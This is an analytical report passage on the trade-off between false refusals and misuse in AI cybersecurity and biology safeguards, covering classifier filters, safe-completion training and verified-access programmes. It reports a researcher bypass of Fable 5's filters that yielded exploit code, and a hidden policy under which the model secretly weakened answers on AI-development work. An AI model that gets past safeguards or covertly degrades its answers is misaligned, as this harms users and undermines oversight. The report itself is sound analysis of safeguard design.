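The method of counting refusals is a more general weakness. The researchers searched the answers for set phrases, including "potentially malicious", which could easily occur in a helpful answer about malicious software. In a sample of 200 answers, the search found refusals in 50% and human judges found them in 35%. About a third of the flagged answers were not refusals, and the search also missed a few real ones. Because the set phrases included such warnings, the search may have exaggerated refusals most for the tasks that seem to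 have the highest rates. The overall rate of 12.2% is probably more reliable than the ranking of tasks. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, but the count also includes deflections and answers too vague to use.

All three models date from 2024. The data included no requests from attackers, so a model that answered every request would get a perfect score, and the study cannot show whether Claude's higher refusal rate provided any protection.

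In biology, *BioFirewall* (2026) covers both kinds of error for newer models. It reports how often three Claude models refused to work with toxin sequences and how often they refused to work with benign ones.

| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused benign sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Haiku 4.5 refused no sequences, so it had no false refusals. Opus 4.8 refused toxins about as often as Sonnet 5, given the margin of error, but refused less than a fifth as many benign sequences. This is close to a real reduction in the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and allowing legitimate ones. However, the test classifies sequences without regard to who submits them. A laboratory working on an antidote would also submit a toxin sequence, and refusing it would also be a mistake.

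### Judging the request instead of the sender

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, propose that developers judge the technical content of a request instead of guessing at the sender's intent. Experts rate each request on five dimensions, ignoring any stated purpose.

- **Offensive action contribution** is the share of an attack's total work that the system would do by complying.
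- **Offensive risk** is the likely harm if the sender is an attacker, including how far it could spread and whether anyone could reverse it.
- **Technical complexity** is the level of expertise in the answer. A simple answer adds little to what an attacker could find with a search engine.
- **Defensive benefit** is how much the answer could improve the security of the user or the user's organisation.
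- **Expected frequency for legitimate users** is how often such a request comes up in ordinary work.

Checking a private program for common security flaws contributes only minimally to an attack, and defenders often ask for it. If the sender also asks for code that exploits the flaws, the contribution becomes meaningful. If he asks the system to find targets and run the code against them, it is close to the whole attack. Many policies built on these ratings would allow both the hospital engineer's original request and the extortionist's identical one, because the framework limits how much help everyone may have without identifying who is malicious.

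The experts also gave different ratings to some requests that other methods treat alike. Linder and colleagues compare two questions about making software start automatically, one on Windows and one on a type of network equipment. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put both in the same class, but the experts rated the Windows question as less risky and more common in legitimate work. Their reasons were that ordinary Windows programs often start this way and that antivirus software would probably notice a malicious one.

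The framework resembles the inequality in the first section, (1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*. Its dimensions for defensive benefit and frequency of legitimate use correspond roughly to the left side, and those for contribution and risk correspond roughly to *H*. It has no dimension for how often malicious people make the request, which would be needed to estimate *p*. Linder and colleagues suggest adding one later.

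A developer still has to turn the ratings into rules. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* gives an example policy that allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, and says it would probably block many useful defensive requests. Other policies use all five ratings and permit more. Two companies could agree on every rating and still choose different rules, and a company losing customers could loosen its rules by changing one threshold. Outsiders could at least see the change if the company published its rules.

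Experts rated the requests by hand, but a commercial system would need software to do it. The experts sometimes disagreed, and Linder and colleagues call the ratings for frequency "highly subjective". The framework also considers one request at a time, so it does not address harmful projects split into requests that look innocent.

### Limiting the answer instead of refusing

OpenAI also moved away from guessing at intent, but it changed what the model may say. It had trained earlier models to comply fully if they judged a request acceptable and to refuse otherwise. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a failure of this approach, in which OpenAI's o3 model gave a full technical answer to a question about igniting a material used in fireworks but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded a little more suspicious.

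For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced what it calls safe completions. During training, each answer to a sensitive request gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model earns the reward

*r* = *h* × *s*.

In an invented example, a complete set of dangerous instructions scores 1 for helpfulness (*h*) and 0 for safety (*s*), for a reward of 0. A bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation without the dangerous details scores 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to explain. Suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal also counts as help.

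The safety score depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier. Someone who asks how thieves steal cars may get a broad overview of well-known methods. OpenAI kept one rule about intent, under which the model declines if the user clearly says he wants to hurt someone. This makes sense because admitting harmful intent is stronger evidence than claiming an innocent purpose.

OpenAI compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in whether they received safe-completion or refusal training. On about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on others, except that it was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. In a separate comparison, human judges who had not seen OpenAI's rules rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with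 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained version's in 30%.

A comparison of o3 with GPT-5 showed larger gains, but those models differ in many other ways. On biological questions, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The method therefore seems to make unsafe answers less harmful as well as less frequent.

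The first comparison is good evidence that the trade-off shrank for the average user, though it may have grown for some specialists. A licensed fireworks technician got the full calculation from o3, while GPT-5 gave him general advice and told him to consult the manufacturer. In OpenAI's scoring, an answer that only partly meets the request gets 3 out of 4 for helpfulness. A student may be satisfied with such an answer, but it is still a false refusal for a hospital engineer who needs to know which line of her program is faulty. Some later research keeps the refusals and improves their wording. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to make refusals include reasons and alternatives without changing which requests are refused.

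### What filters cost to run

Developers also place separate filters around their models, which requires extra computing power. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. The new system adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries.

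Most of the saving comes from examining suspicious exchanges more closely than ordinary ones. The average cost of checking an exchange is

first check + (share passed on × second check).

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier two-stage version in which the first check used about a third as much computation as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second check uses 1 unit of computation, the average is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units. In the final system, the first check is a probe, a very small program that reads numbers the model has already computed while answering. The probe uses almost no extra computation and passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the average is about 0.055 units. This matches the roughly eightfold saving the paper reports.

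Their own comparison shows a smaller improvement in refusals than the headline figures.

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Checks question and answer together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

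In the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%, the first figure comes from an earlier study. In this table, the refusal rate falls only from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. The largest improvement by far is in the amount of computation required. The gain in security is likely but uncertain. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the old system's rate, they would have expected about four, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

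A refusal rate of 0.05% also understates how often the people most affected are refused, because it covers all traffic and hardly any of that concerns weapons. If one request in 1,000 touched on a sensitive subject and all the refusals fell on those requests, the filter would refuse half of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that the first generation of filters also made more mistakes on specialist questions, wrongly flagging 1.5% of basic chemistry questions and 26% of expert ones. Larger filters made fewer such mistakes at the same level of security. But the problem remains, since *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 cut its score on a set of graduate science questions from 93% to 56%.

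Google's filters against cyber misuse similarly use a probe to decide the clear cases and pass uncertain ones to a language model. Kramár and colleagues report that the combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost, but that their techniques did little against attackers who adapt to the filter. When setting the thresholds, they gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests.

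A developer could make that choice without putting its customers ahead of potential victims, because malicious requests are rare. In the example with 100 malicious requests in a million and $200,000 of harm from each, one percentage point of false alarms costs society about five times as much as one percentage point of missed misuse, so a developer that counted all the harm would still give false alarms more weight.

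Users sometimes pay for requests that are wrongly refused. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the company charges for some requests that its filters block before the model has written anything, including those blocked by the biology filter. Anthropic does this to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive, and charges only for blocks by the filters with the fewest false alarms.

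### Better filters and wider margins

A developer with a better filter can catch more misuse at the same rate of false refusals, or catch the same amount of misuse and annoy fewer customers with false refusals. Cunningham and colleagues mostly took the first approach in their tests, setting each filter to flag about 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations and then measuring how well it resisted attack.

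Anthropic also adjusts what it calls a safety margin. According to its description of the safeguards on Fable 5, the filters block some requests the company would prefer to allow so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Widening the margin, like changing from the looser filter to the strict one, catches more misuse but causes more false refusals, without making the filters better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models and kept it wide for Fable 5.1 because of that model's greater ability in cyber operations. A company that cared only about keeping customers would have had reason to narrow it.

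Fable 5.1 combines a wide margin with two other kinds of change. According to the system card, its filters block fewer ordinary defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's did and resist automated attacks about as well, which reduces the trade-off between helpfulness and risk. Anthropic also decided to let all users search source code for flaws, while still blocking searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. This second change is to the policy on which requests to allow, so a resulting drop in refusals is not evidence about the filter's accuracy.

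A single figure can combine these changes. Kelly, writing on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic's estimate that users of its coding tool will see around 60% fewer interruptions per session than under Fable 5's earlier safeguards. Kelly also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but some of the reduction may come from allowing requests that Anthropic used to block on purpose.

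Anthropic's rule for finding flaws also depends on its competitors. The company aims to let Fable 5 find only the flaws that other widely available models can also find, because refusal prevents little when the extortionist can use another model. The rule also gives defenders more help. But if every developer followed the same rule, one company's release of a more capable and less restricted model would loosen the restrictions on all the others, even if nobody's filter had improved.

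Developers can also shrink the trade-off by making each mistake less harmful. Fable 5.1 usually passes a flagged request to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it, which is known as fallback. If the older model's answer is 80% as useful to the engineer, she loses a fifth as much from a false alarm as she would from a refusal. The extortionist gets the weaker answer too, so fallback is useful only where the older model adds little to what he could already do.

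None of these methods identifies the person making a request. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 classes penetration testing, in which a specialist breaks into a client's system with permission, as high-risk work. The filters block this category even though professionals do such work every day. The company says legitimate cases differ from harmful ones in who is doing the work and under what authority. It expects to keep blocking such requests until it can better restrict access to people it knows to be trustworthy, which requires checking identity as well as text.

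## Programmes that give verified users fewer restrictions

The hospital engineer has an employer, a staff account and perhaps a professional certificate. The extortionist can easily copy her words, but he would have to steal or forge proof of her job and qualifications. Verified access lets the developer ask for that proof, so it no longer has to treat the two senders alike. The developer must still decide how much proof to require, and legitimate users who cannot or will not provide it face the same refusals as before.

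### Wybitul's proposal

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes how such a system could work. The developer and experts in a field first sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk, and decide what a user must prove to access each category. The system then handles each question in four steps.

1. The model starts to answer.
2. A classifier checks whether the answer belongs to one of the categories.
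3. If it does, the system looks up whether the user has the credential for that category.
4. If the user has it, the system releases the answer. If not, it withholds the answer and names the credential that would unlock it.

In an example from pathogen biology, anyone can access basic knowledge, but users need an identity check for gene-editing protocols and a biosafety certificate for details of viral surface proteins. When the classifier's result is uncertain, the system could let the model finish its answer but log the exchange and review the answer before releasing it.

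This would hinder an attacker who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking questions. By default, the system refuses to answer any question in a sensitive category, so the attacker would need a credential for each category, however he worded the questions.

Wybitul argues that verification is a strict improvement when the developer requires it only for answers it would otherwise refuse to give, because legitimate users can still accept the refusal or choose to prove who they are. He adds that safety need not suffer if the checks are strict enough to deter nearly all attackers.

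How strict verification needs to be depends on the benefit and harm of answering the people who pass it. In the first section's invented example of 1,000 senders, 10 of them extortionists, answering everybody does $101,000 more harm than good. Suppose that half of the 990 legitimate senders verify themselves and one extortionist also passes. Answering only verified senders then creates $49,500 of benefit (495 × $100) and $20,000 of harm, which is better than answering or refusing everybody. If three extortionists passed, refusing everybody would be better.

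Requiring credentials for answers that are now freely available burdens users more, because they lose access they already had. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The share would probably be much higher in cybersecurity, where risky requests resemble ordinary programming.

He did not build or test the system. He suggests three ways to enforce the categories: separate models, separate modules inside one model, or filters around a model. Separate models are the hardest to trick, because the public model lacks the sensitive knowledge, but a developer might need dozens of them. The modules are still theoretical. Filters already exist, but a small one can miss what a larger model understands.

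### What a credential proves

A forged passport costs money, unlike a typed claim, and a real one links the request to a person the police can find. Wybitul puts the price of an ordinary identity check at under $2 per user, and expects it mainly to deter attackers and leave a trail for investigators. The check is weak evidence of a user's purpose, because criminals can also have genuine passports. A professional certificate is stronger evidence because it takes longer to earn and fewer criminals have one.

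Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* explains that credentials suit advanced requests in particular because few people need expert techniques, and most who need them work for known organisations that can pass a check.

Access given to a verified user can still be misused. A verified engineer may turn to crime, a thief may take over her account, or her employer may use her work to harm people. Developers have rules for each risk. Anthropic stores conversations so that it can look for misuse, and may withdraw access. OpenAI requires individuals to sign in with a physical security key, which a thief cannot copy remotely. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

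None of these rules covers what happens after the answer leaves the developer's system, nor do they make the model itself reliable. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) warns that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from misalignment as well as misuse, and advises customers to run them isolated from sensitive systems.

### Project Glasswing

The narrowest of the current programmes, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026, when Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead gave the model to about 50 organisations. Its listed launch partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

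In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements, and for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

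The first partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity. This is good evidence that the model was useful to defenders, but nobody can calculate how many attacks it prevented without knowing how many of those flaws attackers would have found.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic chose Glasswing partners for the importance of their software, but security professionals can apply to the Cyber Verification Program themselves. In July the program was free, had one tier and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. It now has three tiers and also covers Mythos models. The table compares these tiers with the two in OpenAI's programme.

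| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None |
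| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Similar to Defense Access | None given |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests, vulnerability research | None given |

The hospital engineer needs none of this to search her own source code for flaws. She may need Defense Access to confirm that an attacker could use one of them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires individual applicants to show a government photo ID and may also require a live selfie. Organisations must supply their legal name, address and registration number, and protect their accounts with more than a password.

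For Red Team Access, an organisation must also run background checks and prove its experience. A testing firm can show an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw listed in the public catalogue. A smaller firm without such proof can qualify if it has existed for a year and has at least two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Up to 75 people in each organisation can use this tier. If a company that connects through Anthropic's developer console exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it has 75 users or fewer.

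Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access, and members of Glasswing move into this tier without a new review. In all tiers, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approval covers an organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use Claude on its clients' systems needs separate permission and cannot yet offer clients a product that lets them prompt the model.

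This is an example of Wybitul's distinction between models and filters. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same model, so verified and unverified customers get the same model with different safeguards. There is a similar verification programme for life scientists.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who supplied more proof, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August it reorganised the tiers as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

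Daybreak Red unlocks far more than Daybreak Blue. In an internal test, OpenAI measured how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model's own training still makes it refuse nearly all of these requests. An untrustworthy user who obtained Red access would get the same help as a trustworthy one.

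Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and use a physical security key. Once approved, they get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, they face the same safeguards as unverified users, because OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on those models only for customers with Red. OpenAI says that a few individuals have Red by exception.

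Organisations describe their security work and the people who will do it. They may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and may not resell access or use it to serve their own customers. If an organisation breaks the legal terms and a third party is harmed, the organisation must cover OpenAI's liabilities, without the usual limits on what it owes. This gives the organisation good reason to guard its accounts. It also lowers *h*, the share of the harm that falls on the developer, whenever the organisation can afford to pay.

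OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Neither company's published rules give the number of applicants, the share approved, or how often verified users have abused their access.

### What verification costs the people it is meant to help

Many companies buy AI services on the condition that the developer does not store their requests, an arrangement known as zero data retention. Verified access usually ends this arrangement, since monitoring requires records. Anthropic lets organisations keep an exemption they already hold for its Fable or Mythos models, and plans to let others store the records in cloud systems they control. OpenAI's approval does not include zero data retention by default.

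A hospital that joins such a programme may have to let another company hold details of its unrepaired security flaws. Wybitul warns that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. A leaked record of which organisations were examining which flaws would help an attacker.

The checks also produce errors. In July Anthropic said it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake. OpenAI found a fault in its identity checks and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It told their owners to apply again but did not promise to restore access.

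Delay matters most during an attack. A hospital planning next month's tests can tolerate a two-day wait, but that is too long if its records are already locked. Anthropic's target wait has also changed, from two business days in July to seven in a later version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page. Anthropic now has targets for each tier, and acknowledges missing the one for Red Team Access because of high demand.

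In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer writes that Claude found a simple security problem in a product he was working on, but its safeguards then stopped it from helping him fix it. He objected to the verification programme because he would have to show a passport, wait several days and lose any exemption from data storage, with no guarantee of approval. The programme didn't help him, because switching to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, was quicker than applying. GLM 5.3 demonstrated the problem and helped him fix it. Anthropic says that ordinary repairs don't require verification, so Claude's safeguards were probably triggered by mistake.

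Some applicants cannot qualify. A new one-person testing firm has no second certified tester, so it would need a public credit or an accreditation to reach Anthropic's middle tier. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access, which may rule out honest companies because of their governments. Wybitul foresaw that some professional certificates would not be available in every country and proposed manual approval for researchers who cannot get one.

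A developer's approval may not be enough to keep access either. According to an update to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company suspended access to both models on 12 June, after the US government issued an export-control directive. Anthropic was later able to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that the government had approved. Foreign partners that had already passed Anthropic's checks had no assurance of keeping the model.

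### Who gets the strongest tools

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, objected early on that restricted access concentrates power. If AI becomes very powerful, he argued, people with full access to a model will have an enormous advantage over people who can use it only through a limited service. They can also use the model to build better ones, so the gap will grow. Others would have strong reasons to steal the technology or take control of the organisations that hold it. Howard preferred open models because he thought most people would use them to create and protect, and a wide range of experts could look for threats.

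He was arguing against proposals to license AI development, and he used "full access" to mean having the model's parameters, which Glasswing partners don't get. Verified users get more help from the model than the public does, but have less control over it than the developer. His objection is still a serious one, because Glasswing's launch partners include several of the world's largest technology companies, as well as Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. Early access could help those three improve their products in ways that smaller competitors cannot match. Verified status also has some marketing value already. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a security company's admission to Anthropic's programme as business news.

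A defensive reason for starting with large organisations is that a flaw in widely used software endangers everyone who runs it. When Microsoft repairs a server program, a small hospital that uses the program becomes safer without using Mythos, though the repair doesn't protect software the hospital wrote itself.

The main reply to Howard is that releasing a model to everyone also helps attackers, who need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to fix all of them. Anthropic presents its restrictions as a head start. In June it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

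A head start helps defenders only to the extent that they repair flaws before attackers catch up. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports that its work on 41 open-source projects identified 858 issues and produced 263 patches, of which maintainers accepted 143. Some of the issues may turn out to be harmless, but repairs clearly lag behind discoveries. Giving more people the means to find flaws would not close that gap unless they also helped to fix them.

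Much of the disagreement depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. The engineer with the simple flaw argues that criminals just use models without safeguards, and he is plainly right about flaws that GLM 5.3 could demonstrate. His argument applies much less to advanced attacks, for which Mythos or GPT-5.6-Cyber may be well ahead of anything freely available. As open-weight models improve, verification should be justified for fewer tasks, unless the restricted models stay ahead.

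Anthropic has begun to offer smaller organisations another route. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a finished result, such as a suggested patch. The customer cannot tell the model to write an exploit, which reduces the need to trust each user. However, a patch also shows a skilled attacker where the flaw was, so the product must still prevent people from scanning code that isn't theirs.

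### What competition does to the checks

A developer has a clear commercial reason to offer verified access if it would otherwise refuse dual-use requests, because it wins back professionals who might have left, but not if it would otherwise answer everybody. If the developer receives a tenth of the benefit and bears a fiftieth of the harm, as in the first section, it gains $4,550 when 495 legitimate senders and one extortionist are verified, compared with $5,900 when it answers all 1,000 senders without checks. If one extortionist still got through, verification would be more profitable than answering everybody only if more than 630 of the 990 legitimate senders completed it. Society would be better off with verification than with refusing everybody if more than 200 did.

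Developers therefore have a strong reason to make the process easy. They can speed up reviews and clarify forms, which helps everyone except attackers, or they can ask for less proof. If, for example, a weaker check brings in 700 legitimate senders but lets five extortionists through, the developer's gain rises from $4,550 to $5,000, while society goes from a net benefit of $29,500 to a net loss of $30,000. As with refusals, a careful developer's strictness also protects people less when a rival is lax.

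The published rules mostly show developers unlocking more for verified users while demanding stronger security. Anthropic added Mythos models and offensive work to its programme, but from 15 December it will require even the lowest tier to use phishing-resistant sign-in methods and give up long-lived access keys. In August OpenAI described both Daybreak tiers as available to approved individuals, but its current rules no longer let individuals apply for Red. Complaints from security researchers also led OpenAI to train GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less than its predecessor, which completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests. That change loosened restrictions on verified users without visibly weakening the checks on who they are. However, published rules don't show how strictly reviewers apply them, and a company could approve doubtful applicants without changing its rules.

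Another worry is that if customers will pay to avoid false refusals, a developer has less reason to reduce them for everyone else. So far the companies charge for using the models and not for verification, though applicants to Anthropic's programme and individual applicants to OpenAI's need a paid account. Mythos 5.2 costs from $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. OpenAI says buying a contract does not guarantee access to Daybreak. It has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. This support helps people who could not otherwise pay and also introduces future customers to the product.

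Anthropic chose to let all Fable 5.1 users search source code for flaws when it could have reserved this for verified customers, which is evidence against the worry. A fuller test would track false refusals among unverified users as the paid programmes grow, but neither company has published that data.

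## How customers and rivals responded to restricted models in 2026

Verified access helps people who apply before they need it. Everyone else has to use the developer's public product, and two episodes in the summer of 2026 show how customers and rivals react when that product is heavily restricted. In June, Anthropic released its most capable public model with unusually broad filters. In July, a company that had just suffered a cyberattack used a Chinese model to analyse the evidence because leading American models would not.

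### Broad filters for a quick launch

Claude Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June. Until then, Anthropic had offered models in its class only to selected partners. Filters checked each request. If a request seemed to concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system passed it to the older Opus 4.8 and told the user. Anthropic admitted that the filters were stricter than ideal and estimated that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

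Fallbacks fell mainly on users in certain professions. The launch filters stopped almost all biology queries, so a virologist could hardly use Fable 5 for her work, while an accountant might never have noticed a filter. If fallbacks had instead occurred at random in 5% of sessions, someone with 20 sessions a month would have had a 64% chance of encountering at least one.

The filters were this broad partly because Anthropic was in a hurry. It wrote at launch that its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The company accepted false refusals to avoid that delay. Pressure to release quickly can therefore make a system more restrictive. It can also add risk, because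 a company with more time could have kept the model among its partners until the filters were better. Anthropic gives the benefit to users as its reason for hurrying and does not mention rivals, though The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* points out that the company was also preparing for a public share sale.

Early opinions of Claude Fable 5 were mostly good, even among people who noticed the filters. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called it a "super exciting release" with safeguards that were "a little too trigger-happy". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) also quotes Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school and found that the model outperformed nearly every other public model he had used by a considerable margin. Customers who agree with him have good reason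 to tolerate some false refusals.

### The limits that users could not see

The fiercest complaints were about a restriction that affected far fewer requests. Anthropic disclosed in one paragraph of Fable 5's 319-page system card that when the model detected work on cutting-edge AI development, such as building systems to train large models, it would deliberately weaken its answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

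For a legitimate user, a secretly weakened answer is a false refusal that is hard to recognize. A hospital engineer who is openly refused can try another company's model, but if she gets a poor answer that looks like the system's best effort, she may act on it. Hidden limits also weaken the market's response to false refusals, because customers can't leave over limits they don't notice.

Critics objected to the secrecy and the motive. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limits "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that they strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried. Unlike a filter against extortionists, which loses a developer sales, this restriction could also have slowed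 Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic defended it as a way to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms.

Within two days Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation, which describes a real technical trade-off. Users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it passes, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target and make fewer mistakes, which let the company launch sooner. The company therefore warned that users might see more false positives as it refined its filters.

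After the criticism, Anthropic made the restriction visible to users but kept it in place. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, thought Anthropic should have dropped it altogether. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the filters still catch a narrow set of tasks, including designing AI chips and infrastructure for training across many machines.

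The reversal came too quickly for lost sales to have caused it. Anthropic may have feared losing customers later, worried about its reputation because it had confidentially filed to sell shares a little over a week earlier, or agreed with its critics, and the apology is equally consistent with all three.

### Eighteen days under a government order

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

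The government prompted this suspension, not a loss of customers to competitors. It acted on a report that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past Fable 5's filters. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

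Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more innocent requests during routine coding. If the company's tests are right, programmers now get more false refusals so that Fable 5 will not do something that Haiku 4.5 still does. Officials notice a jailbreak more easily than they notice interruptions to thousands of programmers, so a company that wants its product back has reason to fix the jailbreak.

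The order also affected rivals that might have taken Fable 5's customers. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might move toward models from their own countries, which China has and Europe largely lacks. These customers would be responding to the risk that Washington could cut them off, and a developer cannot remove that risk by loosening its filters.

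Some rivals responded by cooperating. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners began drafting a common scale with Anthropic for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first measure. If companies and governments accepted such a scale, a developer could leave a minor gap open without looking careless beside its competitors. But the scale would not stop a developer from choosing loose filters.

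### Better filters or more accepted risk

In August Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology filter, which sends some requests to a less capable model. Anthropic reported that these fallbacks fell by about 85% for biology requests in its own tests. Users can now get more help with laboratory results, symptoms and school biology, and doctors can get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model, so Anthropic does not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development.

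Fallbacks could become less frequent because the filter is more accurate or because it is more permissive. In a hypothetical example, users send 10,000 biology requests, 20 of which are malicious.

| | Launch filter | New filter, if more accurate | New filter, if more permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to a less capable model | 9,000 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Malicious requests among them | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
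| Fall in fallbacks | | 85% | 85% |

Customers would be equally pleased with either new filter, but the permissive one lets six malicious requests through. Malicious requests are so rare that they barely affect the total number of fallbacks, so that total doesn't show the difference between the two filters.

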